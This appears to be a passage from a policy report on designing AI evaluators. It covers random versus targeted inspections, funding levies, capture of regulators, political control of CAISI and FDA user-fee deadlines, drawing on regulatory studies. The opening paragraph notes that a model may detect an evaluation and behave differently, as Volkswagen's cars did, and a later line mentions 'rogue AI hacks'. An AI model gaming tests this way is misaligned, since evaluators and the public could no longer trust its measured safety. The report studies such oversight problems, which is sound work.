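Companies can also learn the test, as Volkswagen did when it programmed millions of diesel cars to detect an official emissions test and run more cleanly during it. An AI developer could train a model on tasks that resemble the evaluator's, and a model may detect a test without anyone intending it to. If either cut d from 0.5 to 0.1, the necessary fine in the example would rise from $320 million to $1.6 billion, even if the evaluator inspected just as often. An evaluator can guard against this by keeping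 some tasks secret, replacing them regularly and not announcing what it will examine.

### What inspections achieved in workplaces and factories

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) polices workplace safety with very few inspectors. A draft of *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2017) reports that OSHA and its state counterparts made 75,000 inspections in 2016, covering less than 1 percent of the 8 million workplaces under OSHA's rules. If a careless employer has a one-in-100 chance of inspection each year, a $40,000 fine costs it an average of $400 a year. If fines were the only reason to comply, hardly any employer would comply.

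Yet inspections do seem to make workplaces safer. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 Californian workplaces that inspectors had chosen at random with 409 similar ones. After an inspection, injuries fell by about 9 percent and the cost of injury claims by 26 percent, and the firms lost no detectable jobs or sales.

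The inspectors chose firms at random, but the researchers didn't have the list the inspectors had chosen from, so they had to find matching firms themselves. The US Department of Labor's review of the study therefore rates the causal evidence as moderate. OSHA is part of the department, so the department had no obvious reason to be harsh.

The same three researchers later studied a federal inspection lottery that covered 13,251 of the country's more dangerous workplaces. In their preplanned analysis, an inspection reduced serious injuries by 4 percent, narrowly missing the usual standard of statistical significance, according to Arnold Ventures, the foundation that supported the study. This estimate is conservative because, within three years, OSHA also inspected about a quarter of the workplaces that the lottery had not selected. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*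 (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) puts the effect at 9 percent, or 2.4 fewer serious injuries per inspection over five years. The benefit is probably real, but it may be only half as large as the Californian study suggested.

An experiment in India had a more discouraging result. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, worked with an environmental regulator to double the rate of inspection at a group of industrial plants, with the extra visits assigned at random. The plants' compliance with pollution limits barely improved. (The same researchers had earlier run an experiment on how companies choose and pay pollution auditors in Gujarat.)

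The regulator was already sending inspectors to the plants it thought were dirtiest. Half the plants received less than one inspection a year, while the worst might receive ten. The extra random visits went mostly to cleaner plants, where inspectors found fewer extreme violators. Duflo and colleagues estimate that an inspection chosen by the regulator reduces pollution three times as much as a random one. That figure comes from simulations with an economic model, so it is less certain than the experiment's direct result. The researchers also found that the regulator knew little about how much each plant polluted, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

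Publicity had the largest effect. In 2009 OSHA told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever the fines from an inspection exceeded $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. It didn't announce the rule publicly. Workplaces fined just above the cutoff are much like those fined just below it, except that only those above it get a press release. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) therefore compared what happened at other workplaces near each group. After a press release, workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres had 73 percent fewer violations.

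Johnson calculates that OSHA would need 210 additional inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release does. His 2017 draft gave a conservative estimate of at least 40, so the number depends heavily on the calculation. But even 40 inspections would cost OSHA far more than a press release.

The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) reports that workplaces improved only in areas where unions were strong. The likely reason is that workers there could use the bad publicity to demand safer conditions. Customers may have mattered too. Starbucks stopped buying from a flavouring manufacturer one week after OSHA publicised the company's violations, according to the Duke Sanford School of Public Policy. Company lawyers also told a former head of OSHA that their clients feared a press release more than a fine.

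### Why the results differ

Random inspections reduced injuries in the United States but barely reduced pollution in India. One reason is that the American inspectors chose at random among workplaces where they had good reason to expect injuries. The Californian study covered industries with many injuries, and the federal programme covered workplaces with two to four times the national injury rate. In India, the random visits were added to a system that had already sent inspectors to the worst plants.

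Employers also benefit from preventing injuries, because they pay less in compensation and lose fewer working days. An inspector who points out a dangerous machine may be telling the owner something useful. A factory gains much less from cutting pollution, since most of the benefit goes to its neighbours.

AI developers benefit more from some inspections than from others. They want to stop thieves from copying their models, so an evaluator who finds a security hole is likely to get their cooperation. They have less to gain from weeks of extra testing for dangers that would mostly harm other people, so the evaluator will need some means of pressure to get it done.

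Johnson's result is compatible with the other two because he studied the neighbours of a workplace that OSHA had publicly shamed, while Levine and Duflo and their colleagues studied inspected workplaces and plants. Publicity can reach hundreds of companies at once, but frontier AI has only a handful of developers, and newspapers already report on them constantly. An evaluator therefore shouldn't expect one press release to have the same effect as 210 inspections.

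### Combining targeted and random checks

Most inspections should go where the evaluator expects the worst problems, as long as it has good information. Johnson, Levine and Toffel found that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries with the same number of inspections by using machine learning to predict where inspections would prevent the most injuries. They estimated that it would have done nearly as well by inspecting where it expected the most injuries. But *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, their article in The Regulatory Review, explains that a poor safety record did not reliably predict current danger.

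Targeting works badly if it relies on companies' own reports. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* describes how choosing workplaces by their injury rates sent inspectors to many firms that were obeying the rules, and missed firms whose rates were low because they reported inaccurately. Under the RAISE Act, large developers must send New York a summary every three months of any assessment of catastrophic risks from their internal use of AI. An evaluator that chose its inspections from these summaries alone would repeat OSHA's mistake, because developers that reported their risks candidly would look more dangerous than those that didn't.

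Information from other people is a useful check. The EU's AI Office has opened separate channels for public complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build products on a developer's models. It needs them because the unit that evaluates models has only 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the Hugging Face hack from a company blog post, as the Chinese business outlet Yicai reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026).

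Random checks can find problems that nobody has reported. They also keep p above zero everywhere, so no company can be sure that a particular shortcut is safe. Because the evaluator doesn't choose which items to check, the results give a fair estimate of how common faults are.

With so few developers, an evaluator should inspect each one every year and choose at random what to examine, such as a week of computer logs, a model that only employees use, or a promise from the company's safety framework.

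Suppose a framework contains 40 promises that could be checked, and the evaluator has time to inspect ten a year. If it draws all ten at random, each promise has a 25 percent chance of inspection. With d at 0.5, deterring a $40 million shortcut takes a fine of $320 million, as before. If the evaluator instead inspects the seven riskiest promises and draws three of the remaining 33 at random, an $80 million fine is enough for the seven, because their inspection is certain. Each of the others has a one in 11 chance of inspection, so the fine for those would have to be $880 million. If the evaluator chose all ten by risk and the developer could guess which ones, no fine would deter shortcuts on the other 30.

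No study has worked out the best ratio of random to targeted checks for AI. Drawing about a third of the checks at random seems a reasonable start while evaluators know little about what happens inside the companies. If random checks find serious faults as often as targeted ones, the evaluator's judgements about risk are adding little and it should look for better information. If random checks find them far less often, as happened in India, the evaluator can safely replace some of them with targeted ones.

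### Pressure without the power to fine

UK AISI and CAISI can't fine anyone, so the penalty F is zero unless someone else penalizes the developer. They can prompt others to do so by publishing their findings, advising government buyers or passing evidence to an authority with legal powers.

An evaluator that publishes its findings should copy OSHA's fixed cutoff for press releases. Before 2009 each regional office decided for itself when to issue them, and some issued almost none. If an evaluator commits in advance to publish every fault above a certain severity, a company has less reason to lobby for an exception, and officials don't have to decide each time whether to offend the company. The notice can name the developer, describe the kind of fault and record whether it has been fixed, without giving details that would help an attacker.

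Publicity also deters a company only if its audience can hurt the company. Few AI researchers belong to strong unions, but they are scarce and can easily find another job, and business customers can switch to a rival's model. Both groups could put pressure on a developer much as workers and Starbucks did, though nobody has measured whether they do. CAISI lost the option of using publicity when the administration stopped it from publishing.

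Governments are also large customers. A ministry could refuse to buy a model unless the developer gives the evaluator access and fixes the serious faults the evaluator finds. In the formula, the profit on the lost contracts counts towards F, and for a large developer it could easily exceed the $1 million fines in the state laws. This works only if the ministry is willing to go without the model. If it badly needs the best one available, the developer can refuse the conditions and expect the ministry to buy anyway. A purchasing rule also gives the evaluator little influence over a model that the developer uses only internally, unless the contract covers that too.

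An evaluator can refer the most serious cases to an enforcer such as a state attorney general, who can demand evidence that a company wouldn't hand over voluntarily. In September 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI as part of an investigation of the Hugging Face incident (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 15 November he sued the company, alleging that it had knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and had misled the public (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). No court has yet ruled on those claims.

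SB 53 didn't cover the hack (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). So an enforcer may be able to act even where an AI law doesn't apply, and an evaluator's technical evidence could be valuable in such a case. New York has made referral easier by letting the office that receives developers' incident reports and risk summaries share them with the attorney general.

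Developers who now cooperate voluntarily may stop if they think every weakness will end up in a lawsuit. An evaluator can reduce this risk by agreeing with them beforehand on which cases it will refer to the enforcer. It could promise not to refer ordinary faults that the company fixes by a deadline, and to refer cases where a company lies, hides an incident or leaves a serious fault unrepaired.

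## Who pays the evaluator, and who can overrule it

A developer that expects an evaluator to publish its faults or report them to a prosecutor has a reason to want that evaluator to have less money or disclose less. Its ability to bring this about depends partly on who funds the evaluator. The money usually comes from one of four sources: an appropriation by the legislature from general taxation, a levy that the law spreads across all firms in an industry, a fee that a company pays for the review of its own product, or voluntary contributions from companies.

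A payer has power over a regulator if it can set the amount it pays, take its money to another regulator, provide so much of the regulator's income that the regulator depends on it, or attach conditions to the money. Bank, nuclear and internet regulators have dealt with these dangers differently, and their experience shows which ones matter most.

### A levy that companies could escape

American banks can choose their regulator by choosing a charter, the licence under which they operate. Until 2011 they could become federally chartered thrifts under the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS). By its own account, the OTS received no appropriation from Congress and was funded by regular levies on thrifts. When a thrift changed its charter, the OTS lost its payments. Countrywide, then the country's largest mortgage lender, switched to the OTS in March 2007 by giving up its national bank charter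 and becoming a thrift.

The agency's largest payer was Washington Mutual, which had $300 billion in assets and 43,000 employees, as Senator Carl Levin told the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee in 2010. According to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011), a Senate subcommittee staff report, the bank paid at least $30 million a year between 2003 and 2008, or 12 to 15 percent of the agency's revenue.

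From 2004 to 2008, examiners at the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) repeatedly criticised Washington Mutual's lending, property appraisals and risk management. The bank repeatedly promised to improve and didn't. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* records that OTS took no enforcement action until the bank was losing billions of dollars. OTS also obstructed examiners from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insured the bank's deposits. Washington Mutual collapsed in September 2008, in the largest bank failure in American history. According to The Regulatory Review's *Report on Financial Crisis Singles Out the Office of Thrift Supervision*, the Senate staff concluded that OTS had long promoted the interests of the thrifts it regulated, a case of capture. Congress abolished the agency and made it harder for troubled banks to change charters.

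The levy is consistent with this account, but it may not have been the main cause. The Treasury's inspector general (Treasury OIG) told senators in 2010 that both OTS and the regulator of national banks had often seen warning signs at banks that later failed, and had not acted soon enough. The national bank regulator was also funded by levies on banks that could leave, so comparing the two can't show how much the levy mattered. The Federal Reserve was also slow to act at Silicon Valley Bank, though it did not depend on that bank's fees.

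Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues made a cleaner comparison in *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014). Federal and state examiners take turns at many state-chartered banks, applying the same rules and the same five-point rating scale. The schedule is fixed in advance, so the researchers could compare two regulators' ratings of the same bank without the bank or either regulator having chosen who came when. Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners. Where state examiners were more lenient than federal ones, banks failed more often and repaid less of their government aid.

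Agarwal and colleagues attributed state regulators' greater leniency mainly to the states' greater concern for their local economies, and found no support for the idea that state officials were lenient to help their own careers. Fear of losing fees would also produce this leniency, since state regulators depend heavily on fees from banks that can switch to a national charter. The federal examiners in the study came from the Federal Reserve and the FDIC, which don't bill state banks for examinations.

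More direct evidence comes from banks that did switch. Rezende (2014), in *The Effects of Bank Charter Switching on Supervisory Ratings*, found that their ratings rose afterward, which suggests that regulators compete for banks by rating newcomers better than similar banks they already supervise. The banking studies give fairly good evidence that a regulator should not have to compete for the companies that fund it, but weaker evidence that fees themselves make examiners lenient.

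### A levy that companies can't escape

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses every commercial reactor in the United States. Reactor owners cannot switch to another regulator, and they can stop paying the commission only by closing or selling their plants. Congress sets the commission's budget each year, about $944 million for fiscal 2025, and the commission recovers more than four-fifths of it from the companies it licenses. A 2019 law requires it to recover nearly all of its budget, excluding the cost of certain work, such as preparing rules for new kinds of reactor.

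The companies pay a flat annual fee of more than $5 million for each operating reactor. The 2019 law limits this fee to roughly its 2015 level plus inflation. The companies also pay an hourly rate, about $320 in fiscal 2025, for reviews of their designs and licences.

The NRC depends on one company even more than OTS did. Constellation runs 21 of the country's roughly 95 reactors, so it pays more than a fifth of the annual reactor fees. But paying a large share of a regulator's income gives a company power over it mainly when the company can move to a friendlier regulator, and Constellation can't. If a reactor closes, the NRC spreads the lost fee over the remaining licensees, within the legal limit, and its budget stays much the same.

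No American power reactor has suffered a meltdown since Three Mile Island in 1979, but this is weak evidence for the funding rules because serious nuclear accidents are rare under any rules. In one well-documented case, the commission also put a company's finances first. In late 2001 its staff suspected cracks in the equipment on top of the reactor at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and prepared an order to shut the plant down by the end of the year. The owner objected, and the commission let the plant run until February. Workers then found that acid had eaten a hole the size of a football into the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The commission's inspector general concluded that the commission had delayed the shutdown largely to spare the owner the cost of closing early.

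The owner of Davis-Besse couldn't choose another regulator and supplied only a small part of the commission's income, so the fees don't explain the decision. The staff seem to have sympathised with a company facing an expensive shutdown on uncertain evidence, and changing who pays would not have prevented that.

The industry complains that the NRC is too slow and too expensive. When President Trump ordered an overhaul of the commission in May 2025, he argued that hourly billing rewards it for long reviews. The order requires fixed deadlines, including 18 months for a decision on a new reactor, and enforces them by capping the hourly fees the commission can collect. If a review exceeds the cap, the commission must pay for the rest itself. Congress had already told the NRC in 2024 to charge advanced reactor developers less, and in 2025 their rate fell to less than half the normal one.

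The criticism of hourly billing is partly right, because a regulator that charges by the hour earns nothing from finishing early, and every additional question becomes a dispute about the bill. But a cap on fees can give staff a financial reason to stop looking. A flat annual levy has neither effect. Fees for reviewing a product have been most important in drug regulation, where companies also negotiate deadlines in return for paying them.

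In June 2025 Trump also dismissed Christopher Hanson, one of the NRC's five commissioners, without giving a cause. The NRC's income came almost entirely from industry, and the law fixed how it was collected, but this did not protect Hanson's job. A levy can make a regulator less dependent on taxpayers and still leave it under the president's influence.

### A levy that companies took to court

Since 2023 the European Commission has charged very large online platforms and search engines for the cost of supervising them under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on illegal and harmful content. The fee applies to services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission estimates its costs for the coming year and divides them among the services according to their number of users. The first estimate was about €45 million. No company pays more than 0.05 percent of its worldwide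 net income.

Because of this cap, a platform that makes no profit pays nothing, however many users it has or however much work it creates for the Commission, which passes the cost to profitable platforms. Meta and TikTok both challenged their bills, and Meta objected that loss-making rivals were leaving others to pay a disproportionate amount.

In September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the Commission's decisions on the first year's fees for Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, but on a narrower ground. The Commission had set out its method for counting users in the individual decisions it sent to the companies. The court held that the method was an essential part of the fee, so the Commission should have put it in a delegated act, a general regulation that the European Parliament and the member states can block.

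The court kept the fees in force for up to 12 months after the judgment became final while the Commission corrected the error, so the companies did not get an immediate refund. The Commission called the correction purely formal and said it would adopt the method in a delegated act and then issue new decisions.

The case shows that a vague formula gives companies something to sue over. It is not an argument against charging an industry for its supervision, because the court did not find the levy itself unlawful. The court prevented a sudden budget shortfall, but a smaller body than the Commission might have struggled to afford even the lawsuit.

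### Money that companies choose to give

A voluntary contribution gives the donor the most power, because the donor can set the amount, decide what the money is for and stop paying. Even an agreement that the donor will not interfere may not limit this power much.

In 2018 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's medical research agency, cancelled a $100 million trial testing whether a daily alcoholic drink protects the heart. Five alcohol companies had pledged nearly $68 million of the cost. The money went through a separate foundation, which was supposed to keep the companies away from the research. But an internal review found NIH staff had courted the industry for years before the gift, and that the planning appeared to favour a finding that moderate drinking is healthy. The trial was also too short to detect harms such as cancer.

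The staff knew what sort of trial would attract the companies' money and planned one, so the companies didn't need to attach a condition. An AI evaluator that depended on gifts would have a similar reason to choose tests that developers expect to pass, or to put off tests they dislike. An evaluator should have enough of its own money to pay for its most important tests.

The table compares the main cases, including the two American AI bodies. The figure for New York assumes that six developers pay equal shares, because it is not yet known which developers will pay the state's levy or how much each will pay.

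| Source of money | Who sets the total | Can a company leave? | Share from the largest company | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thrift levy (OTS) | The regulator | Yes, by changing its charter | 12–15 percent | None in law, but the company can threaten to leave |
| Nuclear fees (NRC) | Congress | Only by closing or selling its reactors | Over 20 percent of annual reactor fees | Deadlines and fee caps set by government |
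| Platform fee (EU) | European Commission | Only by leaving the EU or losing users | Depends on users and profits | None |
| AI levy (New York) | State government | Only by leaving New York | About 17 percent | None |
| Appropriation (CAISSI) | Congress | Does not apply | None | Congress and the administration can direct the work |
| Gifts (NIH alcohol trial) | The donors | Yes, by not giving | About two-thirds from five companies together | Open to negotiation before the gift |

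### New York's levy on AI developers

New York is the first American state to make frontier AI developers pay for their own oversight. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the Department of Financial Services charges large developers "in pro rata shares" for all direct and indirect costs of administering the law. California's similar law has no such charge. According to Morrison Foerster, a 2026 amendment replaced a threshold based on computing power with the current one of $500 million in revenue, which reduced the number of companies that will pay.

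The office that will spend the money, Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), is still very small. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reports that DIGIT announced its first full-time employee in September 2026. The employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, is a lawyer who had been head of compliance at an AI security company. DIGIT began registering developers on 10 November. A week later, the attorney general announced a separate unit to enforce the law, according to *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (EconoTimes, 2026). The Act does not make clear whether the levy can pay for that unit too.

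"Pro rata" means in proportion, but the Act does not specify in proportion to what. If the office costs $12 million a year and six developers qualify, equal shares would be $2 million each, or about 17 percent of the total, slightly more than Washington Mutual's share of OTS's income. If the developers instead paid in proportion to worldwide revenue, with Alphabet at $350 billion, Meta at $165 billion and the other four at $20 billion each, Alphabet would pay about $7.1 million, or 59 percent, and each of the smaller four about $400,000.

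The state could also charge by the number of frontier models or by the computing power used to train them. Either would track the office's workload better than revenue does, since much of Alphabet's revenue comes from advertising. But developers can combine several models under one name, and only they know exactly how much computing power they used, so someone would need to check the numbers.

Even a 59 percent share would be less dangerous than Washington Mutual's 15 percent, because New York divides the office's costs among the developers. OTS charged each thrift according to its own size, so it lost that payment when a thrift left. In New York, if one of six equal payers stopped doing business in the state, the other five would each owe $2.4 million instead of $2 million, and the office would still have $12 million. A developer also can't move to another regulator while keeping its New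 York customers. The Act lets the office accept reports made under an equivalent federal rule, but only for incidents, and the office still receives copies.

The amounts are also too small to matter much to the companies, so a developer that fought its bill would probably be objecting to what the office does with the money.

Still, having so few payers creates two difficulties. The first is that they can easily act together. None of the six companies can take its money elsewhere, but together they can lobby the state for a smaller office, or lobby Washington to override the state's law. Trump's executive order of December 2025 called for a national policy to replace state AI laws, and it set up a task force to challenge those laws in court. A White House official told Spangler that "the most restrictive States should not dictate national AI policy". If Congress overrode the Act or a court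 struck it down, the levy would disappear along with the duties it pays for. A reserve worth several months of costs would at least let the office keep its staff during a long court case.

The other difficulty is the lack of a formula for each developer's share. If the office explains its method only in the billing letters, it will repeat the European Commission's mistake. Davis Polk (2026) notes that the department can make regulations after public notice and comment, so it can adopt a formula openly before sending the first bills. The regulation should also cover what happens when a developer qualifies partway through a year or disputes its share. Since the Act forbids a large developer to operate a frontier model in the state without paying, the office has a strong legal position if the amount is clear.

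Under the Act, the levy can cover only the cost of administering the duties in the law, which are mostly to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. The law does not require developers to submit models for testing, so a company could object if the office used the levy to build a large testing laboratory. The levy is a fairly safe way for New York to fund an office that reads documents, but such an office does a much smaller job than UK AISI.

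### Political control of CAISSI

CAISSI takes no levies from developers, and so avoids the dangers of depending on them. Its trouble in 2026 came from its own government.

In April the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, and Transformer reports that people attributed his removal partly to the administration's hostility to that company. The same month, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials, science and technology policy director Michael Kratsios and national cyber director Sean Cairncross, to help manage the centre, according to a report in The Information that Reuters summarised. In May the Commerce Department removed from its website, without explanation, a section on the centre's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

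On 2 June Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary process for developers to give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before wider release. The order assigned the design of classified tests of cyber capabilities to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA. The head of the NSA would decide when developers and researchers could see the results. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) points out that the Commerce Department, where the existing testers worked, got only an advisory role in designing those tests.

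A week later The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the centre to pause its public reports on models while the government carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the Journal's story, which relied on unnamed sources and identified Cairncross as one of those officials. The centre could still test models and share results inside the government.

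Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head while keeping his existing job (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In October the White House planned to bring three of the centre's senior officials under Kratsios and Cairncross. Two former government officials told the Associated Press that by November the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office (article carried by ABC News). The centre still had no permanent director and was still not publishing its research.

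The Journal reported that the administration's reason for the halt was security. Officials worried that criminals or hostile states could use advanced models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. A published test could help attackers by revealing which model is best at an attack or which safeguard fails. UK AISI also keeps some of its findings private.

But this is a much better reason to withhold dangerous details than to withhold every report. The centre had published evaluations of DeepSeek's Chinese models, including their security weaknesses, which warned American companies against using them. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, made this point in a letter to Cairncross and Kratsios on 26 June (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He supported the NSA's role but asked the administration to let the centre publish as much of its research as possible.

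The administration gave a different reason for changing the reporting lines. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department showed that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes decisions about AI. The centre had indeed played only a peripheral part in the decision to restrict Mythos and Fable, despite having some of the best technical staff in Washington. Defenders of the change told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Critics feared that officials could alter or mute its findings to please the industry.

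Britain's experience gives the defenders some support. UK AISI now belongs to the prime minister's own office, and its closeness to ministers seems to have helped it gain influence. Such closeness doesn't have to make an evaluator less honest. In the American case, the informality is more worrying than the closeness. If officials report to the White House without a written arrangement, outsiders can't tell who is allowed to change a finding, or who did. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a CAISSI test result, but with publication stopped, outsiders would have little chance of finding out if someone had.

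The administration gained this control by changing the people in charge of the centre, the audience for their work and the officials they answered to, without cutting the centre's appropriation. It also has some financial power, because about a third of the centre's operating money this year comes from the Technology Modernization Fund, whose board chair is a White House budget official.

Budget and staffing decisions can badly damage an agency. The Brennan Center reports that CISA, one of the three agencies in charge of the new tests, has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials under Trump. The White House's latest budget would cut another $700 million from it.

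### Rules for the money and rules for the findings

Funding rules can deal with most of the dangers that come from companies. A national evaluator should get most of its money from a levy on large developers. The law should set the formula, and the legislature should set the total for several years at a time. The levy should be based on the evaluator's costs, as New York's is, so that a company can't reduce the evaluator's income by leaving. The law should also forbid the evaluator from taking gifts from the companies it judges.

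An appropriation should still pay for work that doesn't concern the companies that pay the levy, such as testing foreign models that anyone can download. The makers of those models may have no office in the country and would never pay the levy. American developers could fairly object to paying for tests of their Chinese competitors' models.

Setting the total budget for several years would also partly protect the evaluator from a hostile government, but the government could still dismiss the director or withhold the reports. To prevent this, a law has to specify who receives the findings and when the public will see them.

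The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents in America, works under rules of this kind. The law requires it to make its accident reports public. When it sends a budget request or a legislative proposal to the White House, it must send Congress a copy at the same time, and no other official may demand to approve it first. Like CAISI, the board is funded by appropriations. The president can ask Congress to give it less than it requested, but he can't keep the board's own request from Congress.

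An AI evaluator could have a similar duty to publish a summary of each test within, say, 30 days of a model's release. The summary would list any serious faults, the dangers tested for, and how much computing power the evaluator used. Security officials could remove technical details, but not the conclusion that a fault exists. The relevant legislative committee would receive the full report on the same day as ministers, with a record of every change that anyone outside the evaluator had requested.

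New York's law has a much weaker duty. From 2028 the office must write a yearly report on incidents for the governor and legislature, but it must anonymise and combine the information. The incident reports themselves are exempt from the state's freedom of information law. With perhaps six large developers, the office may have to leave out almost everything interesting so that readers can't guess which company was involved. Customers and investors would then learn little they could use to put pressure on the developer.

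If testing is voluntary, a duty to publish the results may lead a developer to refuse to hand over its model. The evaluator could publish the refusal, which would embarrass some companies more than others. The duty works much better with a legal right of access, because the developer then can't avoid a bad report by refusing the test.

Legislatures can also protect the people who write the reports, for example by giving the director a fixed term and allowing dismissal only for misconduct or neglect. In the United States this protection is uncertain. Trump dismissed a member of the NTSB in 2025, as well as Hanson, and the Supreme Court has had to consider how far Congress may restrict the president's power to remove such officials. American legislators should therefore not rely on job security alone. If the law also sets a deadline for each report, the deadline still applies when a president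 replaces the director, and members of Congress can tell when a report is missing.

Congress has not yet given CAISI a deadline of this kind. The bill to establish the centre in law would make the centre harder for a hostile administration to abolish. It also calls for a study of whether the centre should leave NIST and either join another part of the Commerce Department or become a separate agency within it. Some lawmakers have considered moving it to another department, because Commerce exists to promote economic growth, which can conflict with judging whether a product is safe. A move could reduce that conflict, but the centre would still work for the president, and a new department could stop its reports as easily as Commerce did.

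## What user fees did to drug approval

Since 1992, American drug companies have paid the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) part of the cost of reviewing their products. In return, the agency promises to finish most reviews by a deadline. AI developers could offer an evaluator a similar deal, paying for more testers in exchange for a fixed review time. Researchers have argued for almost 20 years about whether the drug deadlines let unsafe products through, and their work helps show which parts of the deal an evaluator could safely accept.

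### The backlog and the bargain

No company may sell a new drug in the United States until the FDA approves it. The company runs trials on patients and submits the results, and FDA doctors, chemists and statisticians check whether the drug is safe and works. By the early 1990s they couldn't keep up. A review took more than 29 months on average in 1992, and regulators abroad were first to approve 70 percent of new medicines, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026). In 1988, AIDS activists protested outside FDA headquarters because patients were dying before new treatments reached them. The delays also cost companies money, since their patents kept running during the review.

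The companies were willing to pay for more reviewers, but they worried that Congress would cut the FDA's appropriation by the same amount, or that the agency would take the money and be no faster. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) addressed both worries, the first by letting the FDA collect fees only if its appropriations stay above a minimum, and the second by having the agency commit to review deadlines. The power to collect fees expires every five years unless Congress renews it.

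### How the fees work

Each year the FDA calculates a revenue target by adjusting the previous year's base amount for inflation, expected workload and a few other costs. The target for fiscal 2025 was $1.479 billion, according to the FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*. The agency aims to raise a fifth of it from application fees and the rest from annual fees on drugs it has already approved.

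In 2025 companies paid for the equivalent of 68 full-price applications, at about $4.3 million each, and for 2,781 approved products, at about $404,000 each. They paid nothing for the equivalent of another 51 applications, mostly because these were for rare diseases or came from small companies applying for the first time. For fiscal 2027 the fees are $4.6 million and about $417,000, according to RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*.

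A company pays the application fee when it applies, whatever the FDA later decides. The agency pools the money instead of assigning it to the review of that company's drug. Approving one more drug also hardly changes the agency's total fee revenue, because the FDA sets the annual fee by dividing a fixed target among all the products. The fee rules therefore give the agency little financial reason to approve any particular drug.

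Relying on annual fees also keeps the income steady. In 2024, application fees were 25 percent below forecast, but annual fees were 6 percent above, and the total was almost exactly as forecast.

The Act sets two minimums to stop Congress from replacing tax money with fees. The FDA's overall appropriation for salaries and expenses and the appropriated money it spends on drug review must each at least match their 1997 levels, adjusted for inflation. In 2025 the minimum for drug review was $288 million and the agency spent $399 million. Congress must also authorise the fee amount in its yearly spending law.

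These minimums rise only with inflation, so they protect the old appropriation without making taxpayers share the cost of growth. Fees covered 7 percent of the cost of the review programme in 1993, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs* (2024), and now cover more than three-quarters.

| Fiscal year | Fees spent | Appropriations spent | Fee share | Staff (full-time equivalents) |
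|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $1,109 million | $390 million | 74% | 4,461 |
| 2022 | $1,130 million | $351 million | 76% | 4,582 |
| 2023 | $1,251 million | $435 million | 74% | 4,807 |
| 2024 | $1,377 million | $395 million | 78% | 5,001 |
| 2025 | $1,360 million | $399 million | 77% | 5,153 |

The minimum for drug review can also hurt the FDA's other work, because if Congress gives the agency less than it needs, the cuts have to come from elsewhere. At first the fees could pay only for work done between an application and a decision, so the staff who watched for side effects after approval had to compete for what was left of the appropriation. Later renewals let the FDA spend fees on drug safety after approval and on advising companies during development.

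### What the deadlines require

Under the 1992 Act, the FDA had to work towards acting on 90 percent of standard applications within 12 months by 1997. For priority drugs, which promise a major improvement in treatment, the limit was six months. The 1997 renewal gradually cut the standard limit to ten months. Since 2012, the review period for most new drugs has started only after a 60-day check that the application is complete, so the limits from submission are about 12 months for standard drugs and 8 months for priority drugs. The Chamber's figures for median approval times today are also 12 and 8 months.

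The FDA can act on an application by approving it or by sending the company a "complete response letter", which lists what is wrong and leaves the drug off the market until the company fixes it. The deadline therefore puts pressure on reviewers to decide, but in principle they can decline to approve the drug.

Carpenter, Bowers and colleagues (2007), in *Deadline Effects in Regulatory Drug Review*, explain why such a limit changes behaviour more than a target for the average would. In the eleventh month of a 12-month review, the FDA gains a lot by finishing because the drug will count towards the 90 percent, but by the thirteenth month it has missed the deadline and finishing quickly no longer helps. The agency risked losing the whole fee programme at the next renewal if it missed too many deadlines. Carpenter and colleagues found that after 1992 approvals clustered just before the deadline.

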